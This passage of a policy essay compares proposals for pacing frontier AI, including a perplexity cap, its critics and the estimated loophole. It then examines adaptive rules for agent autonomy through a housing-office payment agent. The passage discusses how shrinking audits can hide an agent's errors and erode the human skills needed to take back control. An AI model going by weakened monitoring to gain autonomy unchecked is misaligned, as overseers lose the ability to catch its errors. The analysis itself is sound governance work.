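Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might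 build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to control such systems. A waiting period that ended only when the model passed a safety test could adjust to however long that takes, unlike one of fixed length.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers might agree not to go below 6 until they can monitor their models to an agreed standard.

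Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal and published the company's own figures. One advantage is that developers already measure perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a METR researcher who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

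Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that developers need shared measures but sees serious problems with perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through trial and reward. Kaplan warns that the limit would push companies to stay at it and put all their effort into the second stage.

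In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this pattern would hold for them, and companies that could improve only the second stage would probably get better at it.

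Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if developers move past every limit on schedule. But a movable limit can still constrain developers if their safeguards might fail the test and someone else judges them. OpenAI's principles leave open who the judge would be, which matters more than the choice of measure.

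All these proposals limit capability, or how fast it grows, much more than autonomy. The waiting period restricts one use of a new model, but only temporarily. Pacing gives people time to work out how to set autonomy, but they still have to set it separately.

### Whether adaptive rules only ever loosen

The main argument for adaptive rules is that nobody knows enough to write good permanent ones. A mistake in a fixed rule lasts for years, during which people lose useful services if the rule is too strict or are exposed to harm if it is too loose. An adaptive rule limits the damage from either mistake, so regulators can try something before they are certain. This works only if the harm can be reversed as well as the rule. Restoring an approval requirement doesn't return a home to a tenant who has already lost it, so the rules for irreversible actions should start out strict.

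Uncertainty is a real drawback of adaptive rules, but a good rule can keep it small. The housing office knows what its agent has to do to earn more autonomy, even though it can't tell when that will happen. The EU's late postponement created more uncertainty than a published trigger would have.

Regulatory capture is harder to deal with because companies hold most of the evidence, employ many of the experts and propose many of the measures. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning that race. A limit that slows everyone equally also protects whoever is ahead. The limit may still be justified, since a leading company can be right about a danger and profit from saying so. But because it can profit, the company should not choose the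 measure, the threshold and the judge.

Adaptive rules may also drift towards more autonomy without anyone acting in bad faith. Every month without a recorded error seems like a reason to loosen the rules, while tightening them usually takes a visible accident, as it did with Cruise. People also record fewer errors when they check less. Suppose 200 of the housing office's 10,000 payments are wrong each year. Officers who review every payment and catch 60% of the errors find 120. If the office then stops requiring approval for each payment and audits only 5% of them, the same officers find about six. Recorded errors have fallen by 95% although the agent has not improved, and the office will probably face suggestions to audit even less.

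The auditor can correct for this by counting six errors found in a 5% sample as about 120. The rule's threshold for withdrawing autonomy needs the same correction, because two serious errors in any 1,000 payments would rarely show up in a sample of 50.

The office also has to keep people who can do the work. IMDA warns that when agents take over entry-level tasks, staff may lose the basic skills they would need if the agent failed. If the housing office reassigns its reviewers after the first good year, an officer can still switch human approval back on within a minute, but the payments will wait for people who no longer know how to check them. The office should spend part of the $40,000 it saves on keeping a few officers in practice, and the auditor should refuse to renew the agent's permission if those officers can't take over.
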